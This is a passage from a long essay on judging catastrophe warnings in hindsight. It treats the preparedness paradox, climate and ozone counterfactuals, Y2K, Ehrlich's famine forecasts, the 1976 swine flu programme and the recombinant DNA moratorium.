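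Real fires provide only partial tests. Allied bombers burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945, but Robock and Brian Zambri found that any cooling was too small to distinguish from normal variation, as their theory would predict for so little soot. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 km to 23 km over two months as the sun heated it. Smoke over Kuwait had not risen this way, but the 2017 fires showed that it can happen, as the climate models predict. Forest fires cannot show how much soot a burning city would produce. On present evidence the low fuel load in the Los Alamos study looks like a poor guide to a large Asian city, and 5 million tonnes of soot is still an assumption.

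At the request of Congress, the US National Academies reviewed the question in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee traced the chain from weapons to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society. It found that severe effects were possible but that large gaps in knowledge remained, especially early in the chain. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results. It did not choose between the two camps or give a probability.

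### Assessments against duelling papers

The Academy had studied nuclear winter once before, in a 1985 report that also called severe cooling a clear possibility and declined to predict it. For the next forty years, no official American panel reviewed the whole question again. Each research group chose its own war scenario, target city and fuel, so when two results differed by a factor of 25, a reader could not tell how much of the difference came from the physics. The ozone panels also disagreed, but they settled on common assumptions and published one set of figures along with the remaining uncertainties.

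Even so, official reviews missed the ozone hole, which three people found from a long series of measurements. The Academy's four reports in eight years all had the same gap because the panels drew on the same models. Nuclear winter forecasts are much harder to check against measurements, because nobody can measure the climate after a war that has not happened. Researchers can, however, measure how much fuel a city contains and how high the smoke from large fires rises, the points on which the two camps differ most.

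People could also have seen at the time that the two downward revisions had different grounds. Thompson and Schneider lowered the nuclear winter estimate by adding things that certainly exist, such as oceans, wind and rain. The ozone estimate fell mainly because chemists had better numbers for reactions already on their list, which gave little evidence about whether the list was complete. The first kind of revision deserves more trust, but it can still be wrong. The three-dimensional models of 1986 still lacked most of the stratosphere, so they missed the years of cooling that later models found.

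The scientists assessing ozone loss will have to report again by 2030, whatever they conclude this year. The 2025 committee on nuclear war has no such deadline. The United Nations General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up its own scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027.

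## Judging a warning after people acted on it

Governments phased out CFCs, and the ozone layer did not collapse. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, many people conclude that the warning was exaggerated. This is the preparedness paradox, the tendency to think a danger was small because preparation kept the harm small.

### How much a quiet outcome proves

In a hypothetical set of 200 warnings, 100 are about real threats and 100 are about threats that do not exist. If nobody acts, 90 of the real threats do harm. The other 10 and the 100 imaginary threats do none, so when no harm follows a warning, the chance that the threat was real falls from 50% to 10 in 110, or about 9%.

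Now suppose people act on every warning and stop 80% of the real threats. Then 80 real threats and 100 imaginary ones end quietly, so the chance that a threat that ended quietly was real is 80 in 180, or about 44%. A quiet outcome after action lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%, compared with a drop to 9% when nobody acts. Someone who says "nothing happened, so there was nothing to fear" is treating the 44% as if it were 9%.

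People who issued a warning often make the opposite mistake and cite the quiet as proof that they were right. A quiet outcome can never make it more likely that the threat was real. If the action was certain to work, the probability stays the same. Otherwise it falls, as it did here from 50% to 44%.

When people act on a warning and no catastrophe follows, the odds that the threat was real are the earlier odds multiplied by the chance that a real threat would have passed without one. People who disagree about a past warning are therefore often disagreeing about how well the action worked. Suppose a defender and a critic of the warning both started at 50%. The defender, who thinks the action would have stopped 99% of real threats, stays at about 50%, while the critic, who thinks it would have stopped only 20%, drops to 17%. The 1976 swine flu warning was easier to judge because the vaccination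 programme had reached too few people to stop an epidemic.

To judge a warning by more than the absence of a disaster, researchers have corrected old forecasts for assumptions that proved wrong, simulated what would have happened without action, and looked at places where people did little to prepare.

### Correcting for assumptions that failed

A projection of global warming combines an assumption about how fast greenhouse gases will build up with a calculation of how strongly the climate will respond. Climate modellers are experts only on the climate's response. If people emit less than a modeller assumed, perhaps because they acted on a warning, the projection will be too high even if the physics is right.

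Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, found a way to judge the physics separately. They compared projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017. Their main count covered 17 projections and excluded the newest one, because ten years was too short a test. In 10 of the 17, the difference between the projected and observed rates of warming was within the 95% margin of error. Four projections had too much warming and three had too little.

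They then compared the amount of warming per unit of human-caused radiative forcing:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing over the same years, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. TCR, the transient climate response, is roughly the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. If a model projects 0.5°C of warming while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, its implied TCR is 1.85°C. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

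The best-known of these forecasts is James Hansen's from 1988, which featured in his testimony to the US Congress. Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, "perhaps the most plausible". It projected about 54% more warming than occurred by 2017, but it also assumed that forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming, would grow 27% faster than it did. The model's warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21% too high (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error. The wrong assumption about forcing accounts for about half of the excess warming.

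Much of the error in forcing came from methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Countries had signed the Montreal Protocol less than a year before Hansen testified, and they later tightened it several times. His forecast was therefore probably too high partly because governments acted on a different warning, about damage to the ozone layer.

The correction made some projections look better and others worse. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Scenario B's score rose from 0.48 to 0.79 after the correction, but the average over all the projections stayed at 0.69. The score of a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Mitchell had predicted the temperature almost exactly, but only because his calculation overstated the climate's sensitivity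 and understated the growth in forcing, and the two errors offset each other.

A good model can also fail the test under this method. Hansen's Scenario C assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000. Oceans warm slowly, so the model's temperature kept rising for a while, and dividing that warming by a small change in forcing makes the climate look far too sensitive. The same model passed the test under Scenarios A and B. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, acknowledges that the correction, which he helped to devise, does not work well when the change in forcing is far from linear.

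Ross McKitrick, an economist, objected to the statistics. Forcing drifts upward over the years, while in his tests temperature only fluctuates around a trend. An ordinary regression of one on the other can make the relationship look much more precise than it is. McKitrick compared year-to-year changes instead. The models still did not differ significantly from observations, but the margins of error were so wide that they included zero and even negative responses to greenhouse gases. He concluded that the records are too short to test the models.

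He also pointed out that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the early years of the comparison, which made the later warming look steeper. After he removed the effects of volcanoes and of El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, the observed trend since 1988 fell from 0.20°C to 0.15°C per decade, against 0.28°C in Scenario B. If forcing in Scenario B grew 27% too fast, Hansen's model was about 10% too sensitive based on the 0.20°C trend and 47% based on the 0.15°C trend. McKitrick removed the eruption because models do not forecast eruptions. But according to Hausfather and colleagues, Scenarios B and C included volcanic events of their own, so removing volcanic effects only from the observations makes the model look worse than it was.

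His statistical objection is stronger, because it is easy for a projection to agree with observations within a wide margin of error. But one projection from 1971 did fail the test. In it, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the climate by only 0.8°C, compared with 2.0°C to 2.4°C in others of the period. The modellers had also derived the link between forcing and warming from physics before the warming happened, so the match is less likely to be a chance resemblance between two rising lines than if someone had found the pattern afterwards.

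Even a perfect correction tests only the model. People who planned for Scenario B's temperatures planned for 50% more warming than they got. Roger Pielke, the critic of RCP8.5, commented under Schmidt's article that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot", which is true of the temperatures in Scenarios A and B. He had also written in 2008 that there was no point in faulting Hansen for not predicting energy use or policy. The corrected result is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the same physics for the next thirty years.

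### Simulating the path not taken

Once a model has passed such a test, researchers can run it with the emissions people avoided. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) did this for CFCs in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. They noted that scientists had predicted massive ozone losses, but governments acted and the losses did not occur. They wanted to know whether a modern model would still predict those losses.

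In their simulation, nobody warns about CFCs in 1974, and production of CFCs and similar chemicals grows by 3% a year until 2065. The model links chemistry, sunlight and winds, so ozone loss can change the temperature of the stratosphere, which can in turn change the chemistry. By 2020 the world has lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it has lost 67%. The loss speeds up unexpectedly in the 2050s, when the air above the tropics becomes cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere then falls almost to zero within about six years.

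If countries had not protected the ozone layer, the ultraviolet index at noon on a clear summer day in the middle latitudes would pass 30 by 2065. NASA's *The World We Avoided by Protecting the Ozone Layer* notes that 10 counts as extreme. Fair skin would burn in about five minutes instead of fifteen.

The model had reproduced past ozone and chlorine levels well, and a simpler model with different chemistry and dynamics gave similar results, including the collapse over the tropics. These checks give the forecast better support than the no-action projections for COVID-19 had. Still, no one has tested any model on an atmosphere with a third of its ozone left. Richard Stolarski, a team member and ozone research pioneer, told NASA that the quantities "may not be absolutely correct". One known simplification makes the simulated losses too large, because the amount of CFCs in the air is set in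 advance even though the stronger circulation in the simulation would have broken them down sooner.

Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) added the effect on plants in *Avoided atmospheric carbon dioxide increases due to the Montreal Protocol*. Strong ultraviolet light damages leaves and slows photosynthesis, so plants take less carbon dioxide out of the air. With the same 3% growth, they estimated that plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. That would leave an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air (the level in 2021 was about 420) and add 0.5°C to 1.0°C of warming. According to Scientific American, global vegetation in this simulation ends up absorbing about 15% as much carbon as it does with the treaty.

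CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* adds 1.7°C for their direct effect to a central estimate of 0.8°C for the damage to plants, for a total of 2.5°C of avoided warming. Both figures are uncertain. The upper estimate for lost carbon is about twice the lower one, mainly because nobody knows how strongly plants would react to so much ultraviolet light. Ozone is also a greenhouse gas, so losing it cools the planet somewhat, and models do not reproduce this cooling well, according to the review *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*.

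### Would CFCs have kept growing?

All these results depend on the 3% growth rate from *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007). That rate looks cautious for the years just after 1974, because production of the two main CFCs had been growing by 12% to 17% a year. Total CFC production then fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979, as consumers and a few governments turned against spray cans. But from 1979 to 1987, with the warning already public, production grew by about 4% a year, to 1,170,000 tonnes. Velders and colleagues add that established markets such as refrigeration tend to grow about as fast as the economy.

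By 2065, however, growth of 3% a year would raise production to almost 15 times its 1974 level, compared with six times at 2%. Velders and colleagues ran their scenarios only to 2020, marked the years after 2010 as more uncertain and accepted that other scenarios were possible. Newman's team extended one of those scenarios by 45 years.

The simulated governments also do nothing while a third, then half, then two-thirds of the ozone layer disappears. Real governments would surely have noticed, because British scientists at Halley Bay were measuring ozone before anyone suspected CFCs, and by the 2020s people would have been getting sunburnt much faster. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, call it "quite unlikely" that emissions would have grown unchecked to the middle of the century. Paul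 Young, who led the study of plants, told Lancaster University he hoped the world would never have reached the state his team simulated. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, quotes an official ozone assessment that describes growth of 3% to 3.5% a year as an "extreme scenario". The 67% loss is thus a worst case without policy, much as RCP8.5 was, and a poor estimate of what the warning prevented.

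Chipperfield and colleagues chose a shorter and more believable counterfactual, in which production grew by 3% a year from 1987, when countries signed the treaty, to 2013. By then it had only a little more than doubled. They used the actual weather of those years, so they could compare individual seasons. With real emissions, the model closely matched satellite measurements. With growing emissions, the Antarctic hole was 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. Ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes more than doubled, to about 15%. Sunburning ultraviolet light was 8% to 12% stronger in the populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and more than 14% stronger in Britain.

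These figures are less dramatic than Newman's, but they depend on far fewer assumptions. They also cover only the treaty's effect, whereas Newman's simulation removes the 1974 warning itself. Even the treaty's effect is open to argument, because some countries might have cut their emissions without it. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, disputes an earlier analysis that described the first cuts as voluntary. The earlier analysis relied largely on estimated emissions, which overstated the reductions compared with the figures countries reported to the United Nations.

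Delaying the response would still have caused lasting damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. The most common one, CFC-12, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 102 years. If the world had noticed the danger only in 2020, with 17% of its ozone gone, and had stopped all emissions that year, about 61% of the CFC-12 in the air would still have been there in 2070. The best counterfactual for judging the warning is probably a phase-out delayed by perhaps ten or thirty years. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, simulated an earlier response instead, in which the world began replacing CFCs in 1975 with substitutes and practices they judge were feasible at the time. That world had a smaller ozone hole and an earlier recovery than the real one.

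Any count of lives saved or illnesses prevented depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened without the treaty. Willi and colleagues cite an official American estimate that the treaty will prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States by 2165. A count that assumed a late phase-out would be smaller. But the verdict of "averted" does not depend on the exact figure. Aircraft measured the chlorine chemistry inside the ozone hole, part of the predicted harm arrived before the controls took effect, and doubling the emissions in a well-tested model makes that harm much worse.

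### The year 2000 computer problem

To judge the warnings about the ozone layer, researchers had to simulate a world in which no one acted, because every country shares one atmosphere. For the Y2K bug, people could later compare countries and firms that spent heavily on repairing their computers before 1 January 2000 with those that spent very little.

In the 1960s and 1970s computer memory was expensive, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. In 1999 a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99 to get 34. A year later it would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. Other programs might reject a valid bank card as expired, or sort new records as the oldest. Some also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year. Programmers could fix the two-digit years by storing four digits, or by adding a rule that, for example, 00 to 49 meant 2000 to 2049. It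 was harder to find every affected line in millions of old programs, and in the chips that controlled lifts, factories and power stations.

The Canadian computer consultant Peter de Jager brought the problem to wide attention in 1993 with an article called "Doomsday 2000". Most later warnings were vague, but a few had numbers. In 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni gave a 70% chance that the fault would cause a global recession. The consultancy Gartner gave estimates by country the same year. It expected about 15% of companies and government agencies in the best-prepared countries, such as the United States and Britain, to have a failure in at least one critical system. It expected the same for about two-thirds of those in the least prepared countries, including Russia and China.

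*The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, an article on the blog Unintended Consequences, estimates that preparation cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. Perhaps $100 billion of that was spent in the United States, or more than $350 per American.

The failures that followed were few and limited. Some card terminals in British shops failed, slot machines stopped at racetracks in Delaware, and the Pentagon temporarily lost the use of a system that processed images from spy satellites. No country suffered a widespread loss of power, water or banking. The world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000, so Yardeni's forecast had a Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

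Most engineers who had worked on the repairs believed they had prevented a disaster. A special committee of the US Senate agreed in its final report of February 2000, titled *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. Engineers could test an unrepaired system by setting its clock forward, which gave better evidence than the lack of trouble after the date change. When Chrysler tried this at a car factory, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. Programmers found such errors in a great many systems, but few organisations published their results, so nobody could say how often an error would have stopped something important.

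The Australian economist John Quiggin took the opposite view in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), arguing that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. He had suggested in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. He and other sceptics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less than the United States or Australia and had fared about as well. American schools, most of which were not ready a few months beforehand, also fared about as well, as did an estimated 1.5 million small American firms that had repaired nothing. On 3 January 2000, the first working day of the year, the US government's agency for small businesses received about 40 calls about computer trouble, roughly the usual number. Many organisations had also started their 2000 financial year during 1999, which should have caused early failures, but these were rare.

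One reply is that the unprepared received much of the protection without paying for it. A firm in Milan that used an American accounting package got the American repair with its next update, and one that bought new computers in 1999 got machines that already worked. Countries that started late could also copy tested methods and lists of faulty equipment. So the comparison was partly between organisations that had made repairs and others that had received them. This explains well how small firms fared, since most used standard software. But it weakens the case for a good deal of the spending, because a firm whose supplier had already fixed its software had little need to pay consultants to check it. Shared repairs did much less for banks and government departments with custom software, and those organisations had the strongest reason to act.

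Defenders also argued that poorer countries relied less on computers and that their staff were used to working through breakdowns. John Koskinen, who led the American government's preparations, gave this as one reason why there were fewer failures abroad than his team had expected. This explanation is plausible for much of Russia and many developing countries, but less so for Italy or South Korea. Within a country, the organisations with the most to lose probably also prepared the most, so their repairs may have been worth making even if they did no better than the others.

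The third reply is that serious failures did occur, some of them unnoticed for months. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January until May 2000. Because the risk of Down's syndrome depends on the mother's age, more than 150 women received the wrong risk estimate. Two had abortions after being wrongly told their risk was high, and four who had been told their risk was low gave birth to babies with the condition. The case shows that the fault was real and caused harm even though New Year's Day was quiet. But a handful of such cases falls far short of Gartner's two-thirds of organisations.

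The lack of disruption in unprepared countries is weaker evidence against the threat if they all escaped for the same reason. Suppose that, if the threat was real, shared repairs and lower reliance on computers cut an unprepared country's chance of serious disruption from 90% to 30%. One such country escaping disruption then lowers a 50% belief in the threat to 41%. Ten would lower it to about 3% if their chances of disruption were independent. If all ten escaped for the same reason, such as an American software update, they count as little more than one, and the figure stays near 41%. Quiggin's case is strong because his examples are so varied. Small American firms, Italian ministries and Russian utilities had different computers, suppliers and habits, so no single explanation covers them all.

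The warning contained several claims, which should be judged separately. Many unrepaired programs would have produced errors, and repairs averted an unknown but probably large number of them. The claim that countries which did little would suffer widespread breakdowns was wrong. It is unclear whether large banks, telephone companies and power grids in the most computerised countries would have failed badly without repairs, because almost all of them made repairs. Unintended Consequences suggests that the repairs and the hype were both real, and that consultants who sold repairs had a reason to exaggerate. That seems right, although the motive does not show how much anyone exaggerated.

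### What to record before people act

Most of these disputes would have been easier to settle if the people who gave the warning had written down a few more things at the time.

Hausfather and colleagues could test only projections that included both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and for some old papers they had to read the numbers off printed graphs. A forecaster should therefore publish every important assumption as a number for each year, even those that seem too obvious to mention. Keeping a working copy of the model is better still, because others can then rerun it with what people actually did. They would not have to divide one change by another, which causes trouble in cases like Scenario C.

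Forecasters can best help later researchers simulate a world without the warning by recording how long they think inaction would last. To use invented figures, a chemist in 1974 could have estimated that, without an early warning, there was a 50% chance of serious controls by 1990 and a 90% chance by 2010. Researchers could then have simulated different delays and weighted them by probability, without having to argue about whether inaction would have lasted until 2065. Forecasters should also predict something that will happen before any action can affect it. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere and decades to leave it, so a forecast of ozone levels ten years ahead would have tested the chemistry almost regardless of what governments did.

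Comparing places requires an advance list of who is preparing and who is not, a definition of failure, and the number of failures in an ordinary year. In 1998 a forecaster might have predicted that 300 of 1,000 small firms that made no repairs would be unable to send bills for at least a day in January 2000, compared with 50 of 1,000 that did make repairs and 20 in a normal January (these numbers are also invented). If only 25 of the firms that made no repairs had been unable to send bills, the forecast for small firms would have been clearly wrong. The list should also note which firms use the same software, so that nobody counts one supplier's repair as a thousand independent cases of firms avoiding failure. Where it is safe, engineers should run some unrepaired copies of the software past the critical date and publish the results, including the many copies that keep working.

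Whichever method others will use to judge the warning, the forecaster should also state, before anyone acts, how likely the planned action is to stop the threat if it is real. A forecaster who thinks the threat is 50% likely to be real, and gives the action an 80% chance of stopping it, is then committed to lowering that 50% to 44% if no catastrophe follows. A forecaster who could choose the second number afterwards could say 99% and stay at almost 50%.

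## Withdrawing a warning that was wrong

Some warnings fail so clearly that people can judge them without modelling what would otherwise have happened. The people who gave them must then decide whether to admit the mistake. The biologist Paul Ehrlich defended his forecast of mass famine for half a century. American health officials stopped vaccinating against swine flu in 1976 without formally withdrawing the forecast behind the programme. The biologists who warned about splicing DNA in 1974 tested whether their fears were justified, and regulators began to relax the rules within five years.

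### Ehrlich's famines

In May 1968 Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb*, which he and his wife Anne had drafted in about three weeks. It began: "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He also wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, but he dropped that sentence from the 1971 edition.

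The book included detailed stories of famine and collapse, which Ehrlich labelled "just possibilities, not predictions". But Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* points out that he was less careful elsewhere. He told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. Smithsonian magazine dates this remark to 1970 and Retro Report's *Population Bomb* to 1979, so the deadline was either 1985 or 1994.

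Famines did occur in the 1970s, including in Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa. The economist Stephen Devereux, cited in Smithsonian magazine, counted four to five million deaths from starvation in that decade, most of them due to war. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, the death toll was about 2% of the forecast. The world's death rate fell instead of rising, from about 12.5 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 7.6 in 2015, according to Reason. The share of people who go hungry fell from about one in four to one in ten while the population more than doubled.

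### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that people would find new supplies and substitutes faster than they used up the old ones. In October 1980 he and Ehrlich made a $1,000 bet on the prices of five metals that Ehrlich had chosen with two colleagues: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay if the metals cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if they cost less. The price of the basket fell by 36%, according to *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020), and Ehrlich posted a cheque.

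Many textbooks and newspaper columns tell this story, often as proof that resources are not running out. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade he bet on was one of the 15 worst for him.

The 99 bets are much weaker evidence than they seem because they overlap. A bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, and the whole period contains only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that counted only separate decades and found that Simon would have won five of the ten.

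Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019, left out war years and found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time. Leaving out wars is questionable, since someone betting in 1910 could not have excluded them. They also report that the metals' "time price", the hours of work needed to buy them, fell by 87.2% over the whole period. That figure mostly shows how much richer people became. If wages triple and the price of copper stays the same, its time price falls by two-thirds even though copper is no less scarce.

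The bet had a date, a measure and a stake, which few warnings of catastrophe have. But metal prices also depend on recessions, cartels and speculation, so prices over a single decade are weak evidence about scarcity. If Ehrlich's theory gave a 65% chance of higher prices and Simon's gave 45%, an observer who thought both theories equally likely should have lowered the probability of Ehrlich's theory from 50% to 39% after he lost. The bet also did not test the famine forecast, which had already failed by 1980.

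### Did the warning help to prevent famine?

In a 2004 interview with Grist, Ehrlich conceded that there had been less starvation than he or the agricultural experts he had consulted expected. He summed up his experience as "substantial criticism, little embarrassment". He also said that the movement his book helped to fuel had "softened some of the impacts", a claim of averted harm that can be tested against the dates.

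Most of the extra food came from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice. Borlaug's Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), describes how India and Pakistan began trials of short-stemmed Mexican wheat in 1963. India imported 250 tons of the seed in 1965 and 18,000 tons in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from a record 12.3 million tons in 1965 to 16.5 million in 1968 and 20 million in 1970. Plant breeders in the Philippines had a high-yielding rice ready by 1966.

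The Green Revolution began before Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* appeared. William Gaud, the head of the American foreign aid agency, coined the name in a speech on 8 March 1968, two months before the book was published. In the speech, *The Green Revolution* (Gaud, 1968), he said that the critical food problem of the next 20 years could be solved. No major newspaper reviewed Ehrlich's book for four months, and he became famous only after he appeared on the *Tonight Show* in February 1970. That June, TIME reported from a world food congress that experts by then rarely forecast famine.

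Earlier warnings have a better claim to credit than Ehrlich's. Borlaug recalled that around 1965, widespread famine in southern Asia had seemed inevitable. India raised its farm budget by more than a third in 1966–67, and the United States made reforms a condition of aid. Fear of famine probably helped bring about both. But Ehrlich can't take credit for a response to other people's warnings, especially after writing that nothing could prevent the deaths.

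His wife, Anne, argued instead in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* that the population had grown more slowly than they predicted, partly because of the book. Even if she was right, this cannot explain why the famines predicted for the 1970s did not happen. Population growth slowed from about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s to about 1.8% a decade later. If the book had caused the entire slowdown, it would have reduced the number of people to feed in 1980 by only about 3%.

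Anyone who credits the book with reducing births also has to consider how governments reduced them. India sterilised more than 8 million people in little more than a year in the mid-1970s, many by force or by withholding food rations. Dorling (2026) writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged these programmes and China's one-child policy, and also helped to make contraception more widely available. India had started its population programme before the book came out in 1968, so the book's contribution to the coercion is as uncertain as its contribution to the fall in births.

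Ehrlich also told Retro Report in his defence that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person. Stewart Brand, a former student of his who had once organised a public fast against overpopulation, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before someone concludes that the reason for expecting the end was wrong. Ehrlich also admitted to Retro Report that, because he wanted people to act, he had expressed more certainty than he would now.

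In Climate One's *The Population Bomb, 50 Years Later* (2018), Paul Ehrlich said that 200 to 500 million people had starved or died of nutrition-related illness since his book came out. That figure is similar to his original forecast, but it covers fifty years instead of ten and includes deaths from illness.

Ehrlich died in March 2026, and people still disagree about how to describe his record. That November, a tribute in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected to this. She is right about the famines, because Ehrlich's forecast gave a death toll and a decade, and it failed.

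### Swine flu and the missing stopping rule

After the flu outbreak at Fort Dix in early 1976, CDC director David Sencer wrote a memo recommending that the government vaccinate everyone. He described a "strong possibility" of a national epidemic. Political scientist Richard Neustadt and physician Harvey Fineberg later reviewed the episode for the government. Experts told them that their own private estimates of the chance had ranged from 2% to 20%, but nobody had given President Ford such a figure.

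The warning grew stronger as it moved up through the government. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. No scientist had made that projection. Someone had probably doubled the half million American deaths of 1918 to allow for a larger population.

Vaccinations began on 1 October, although no laboratory had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. In November doctors began to report that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Most people with the syndrome recover, but some of these patients died. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after about 40 million vaccinations. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case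 per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg blamed overconfident specialists who had built theories on little evidence, and health officials who were too eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. They also thought the government had decided too much in March, when it could have ordered the vaccine and waited until autumn to decide whether to vaccinate people. Above all, they faulted officials for not setting out the uncertainties in a way that prepared anyone to reconsider.

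One adviser, the public health professor Russell Alexander, asked his colleagues at a March meeting what new evidence would change their minds about vaccinating everyone. He never got a clear answer. Neustadt later taught government officials to ask "Alexander's question" before any large commitment.

One answer is a stopping rule, which sets out in advance what evidence would end or reduce the response. For swine flu, the rule might have been to keep the vaccine in storage if no laboratory had confirmed spread outside Fort Dix by 1 September, and to begin vaccinating if a laboratory confirmed it later. Suppose officials in March thought there was a 10% chance of an epidemic and that, if one was coming, there was a 20% chance of seeing no spread by September. Five months without spread should then have lowered their estimate from 10% to about 2%.

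Sencer's staff had a serious objection to storing the vaccine. A stockpile would have protected fewer people if the epidemic had come, because influenza can cross the country in weeks, and in 1957 it had arrived before most of the vaccine had been used. In September, officials could have weighed that loss against the lower probability of an epidemic, but they had not planned a second decision at which to do so.

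The government dismissed Sencer in 1977. In 2006 he and his former colleague Donald Millar defended the programme, arguing that it is better to overreact than to do too little when lives are at stake. This is a good defence of the March decision to make the vaccine, but a much weaker defence of starting to inject it in October, after months without the virus.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. Berg planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and make people ill, and persuaded him to stop. In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Berg asked scientists to halt certain experiments with such "recombinant" DNA. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research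 will end the world* reports that biologists observed the moratorium even though many disagreed with it.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under strict precautions, but that experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes should not go ahead. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding. The rules set four levels of laboratory containment. For riskier work they also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

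Berg's committee had warned that nobody knew whether the experiments were safe, but it had not forecast an epidemic. Research could resolve much of the uncertainty. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which had been kept in laboratories for decades. When volunteers swallowed it, it soon disappeared from their guts. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into something that could cause an epidemic. Also in 1977, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the most worried in 1974, wrote to the director of the NIH to explain, with his evidence, why he no longer thought the ordinary experiments were dangerous.

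Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH ran the most direct test. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. If the original fear was right, the mice should have caught the virus. None caught it from bacteria with one copy of the viral DNA, whether they swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them. In some related experiments, DNA with two linked copies did cause infections, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics argued that these infections proved a new route of infection was possible, and that the tests covered only one virus and one strain of bacteria.

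The NIH relaxed many of its rules at the end of 1978, moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment in 1980, and had exempted most of it by 1982. It kept the rules for dangerous organisms and rejected a proposal to make the whole system voluntary.

James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but soon decided it was a mistake that had frightened the public about an imaginary danger. The precautions did hinder research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned some of it for several months, and in 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-containment military laboratory in England. Unlike Watson, Berg thought caution had been sensible. He said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but "had no data as a basis for deciding".

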